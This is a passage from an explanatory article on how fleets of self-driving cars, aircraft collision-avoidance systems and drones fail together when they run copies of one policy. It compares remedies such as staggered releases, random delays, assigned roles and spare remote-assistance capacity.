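Gigaflow's policy did better than these examples might suggest. It was trained without any human driving data, yet it beat the previous best results on three benchmarks, including tests with recorded human traffic. One probable reason is that the training varied the rewards from car to car, so the network had to deal with both cautious and pushy versions of itself. Lanes and traffic lights also settle many driving conventions in advance.

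A recorded driver follows the same path whatever the policy does, though, so these tests show whether the policy can avoid people but not whether people can understand it. They can't reproduce a standoff in which two drivers each wait for the other to enter a gap. The benchmarks also include scripted vehicles, but these can't replace another company's driving software, which might have learned different habits. How the policy performs among people who can react is still the more important unknown, since robotaxis will share the road with them for years.

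### Remedies that keep one policy

An operator can also keep a single policy and try to stop its copies from failing together. For each of the five kinds of failure, the table compares four ways of doing this against using a mix of policies.

| Remedy | Same error | Mirrored choices | Clashes in groups | Overload | Partner unlike a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of policies | Helps | Unreliable | Can make it worse | Helps if each policy has its own services | Can make it worse |
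| Staggered releases | Helps with new faults | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Can make it worse |
| Random delays | No effect | Helps if there is time | Unreliable | Helps with short bursts | No effect |
| Assigned roles | No effect | Helps | Helps if one ranking covers the whole group | No effect | Can make it worse |
| Spare capacity | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps | No effect |

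In a **staggered release**, the operator installs new software in a few cars first, so that a new fault can't affect the whole fleet at once. Suppose a fault appears once in 1,000 car-days and 50 out of 1,000 cars run the new version for a week. The fault has only about a 30% chance of appearing in that week, and raising the chance to 95% would take 60 days.

A small trial is even less likely to find failures that involve two copies. If 5% of the cars have the new version and cars meet at random, only one meeting in 400 is between two cars that have it. Such a trial could easily miss a problem like the honking in Waymo's parking lot. A trial in a quiet week is also weak evidence of how the software would handle a blackout.

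Staggering updates delays repairs too, and means that different versions have to work together. This may add very little risk in ordinary encounters. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated 500,000 encounters and found a risk ratio of 1.59% for TCAS version 7.1 and 1.61% for version 7.0 when both crews responded. The versions differ more in encounters like the one over Überlingen, where one crew doesn't follow its advisory. Version 7.0 often fails to reverse its advisory in time, and an aircraft that still runs it has that weakness no matter how many others have been updated.

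**Random delays** can break a tie if the copies draw them independently and have time to wait, but Stroeve shows that they don't always work. In the simulations, two drones flew at the same speed on paths that met at 45 degrees. One followed guidance from ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones. It turned away, turned back towards its route as soon as the guidance allowed, and had to turn away again, so it never got past the other drone. This is called livelock, because the drone keeps moving without making progress. With random delays and sensor errors, it passed behind the other drone in some runs and remained stuck in others.

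When both drones followed the guidance, they could push each other away without either reaching its destination. The first case shows that having only one drone avoid the other wasn't enough here either. Making the manoeuvring drone faster let it pass, but it had to fly an extra 10.6 kilometres.

Random delays can also spread out requests that arrive in a burst, such as radio messages sent at the same moment. They don't help when demand exceeds capacity for hours, as in the San Francisco blackout, because the cars wait before sending a request instead of after. Delays are also dangerous when vehicles are on a collision course.

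The basic address rule assigns each vehicle a role, and in Asmar's simulations of two aircraft it cut the risk about eightfold. It only sets which vehicle yields, so it can't correct an error that both make about the other's position. It can also cause trouble when the other vehicle doesn't behave like a copy, because it limits when a follower may reverse, even if the master's pilot is ignoring the advisory.

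In a larger group, every vehicle has to use the same ranking, or the agreements between pairs can form a circle.

The spare capacity an operator needs depends heavily on the correlation between cars. Suppose that 1,000 cars each need a remote assistant 1% of the time, so 10 need one on average. The operator wants enough staff to cover three standard deviations above that average.

| Correlation between requests | Assistants needed |
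|---|---|
| 0 | About 20 |
| 0.01 | About 41 |
| 0.1 | About 105 |

This rule is rough because correlated requests don't follow a bell curve and can exceed the rule's estimate more often than a bell curve would predict. If requests are independent, a fleet ten times as large needs only about six and a half times as many assistants, since busy cars and idle ones balance out. With a correlation of 0.1, it needs about ten times as many.

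These remedies do little when the partner doesn't behave like a copy, so the policy also has to check what the partner is actually doing. TCAS 7.1 monitors whether aircraft comply with their advisories and can reverse an advisory in time when one doesn't. Because an aircraft without a collision-avoidance system has no advisory telling it to move away, Asmar's version of ACAS X would not level off within 150 feet of one unless the two were already moving apart vertically at more than 250 feet per minute.
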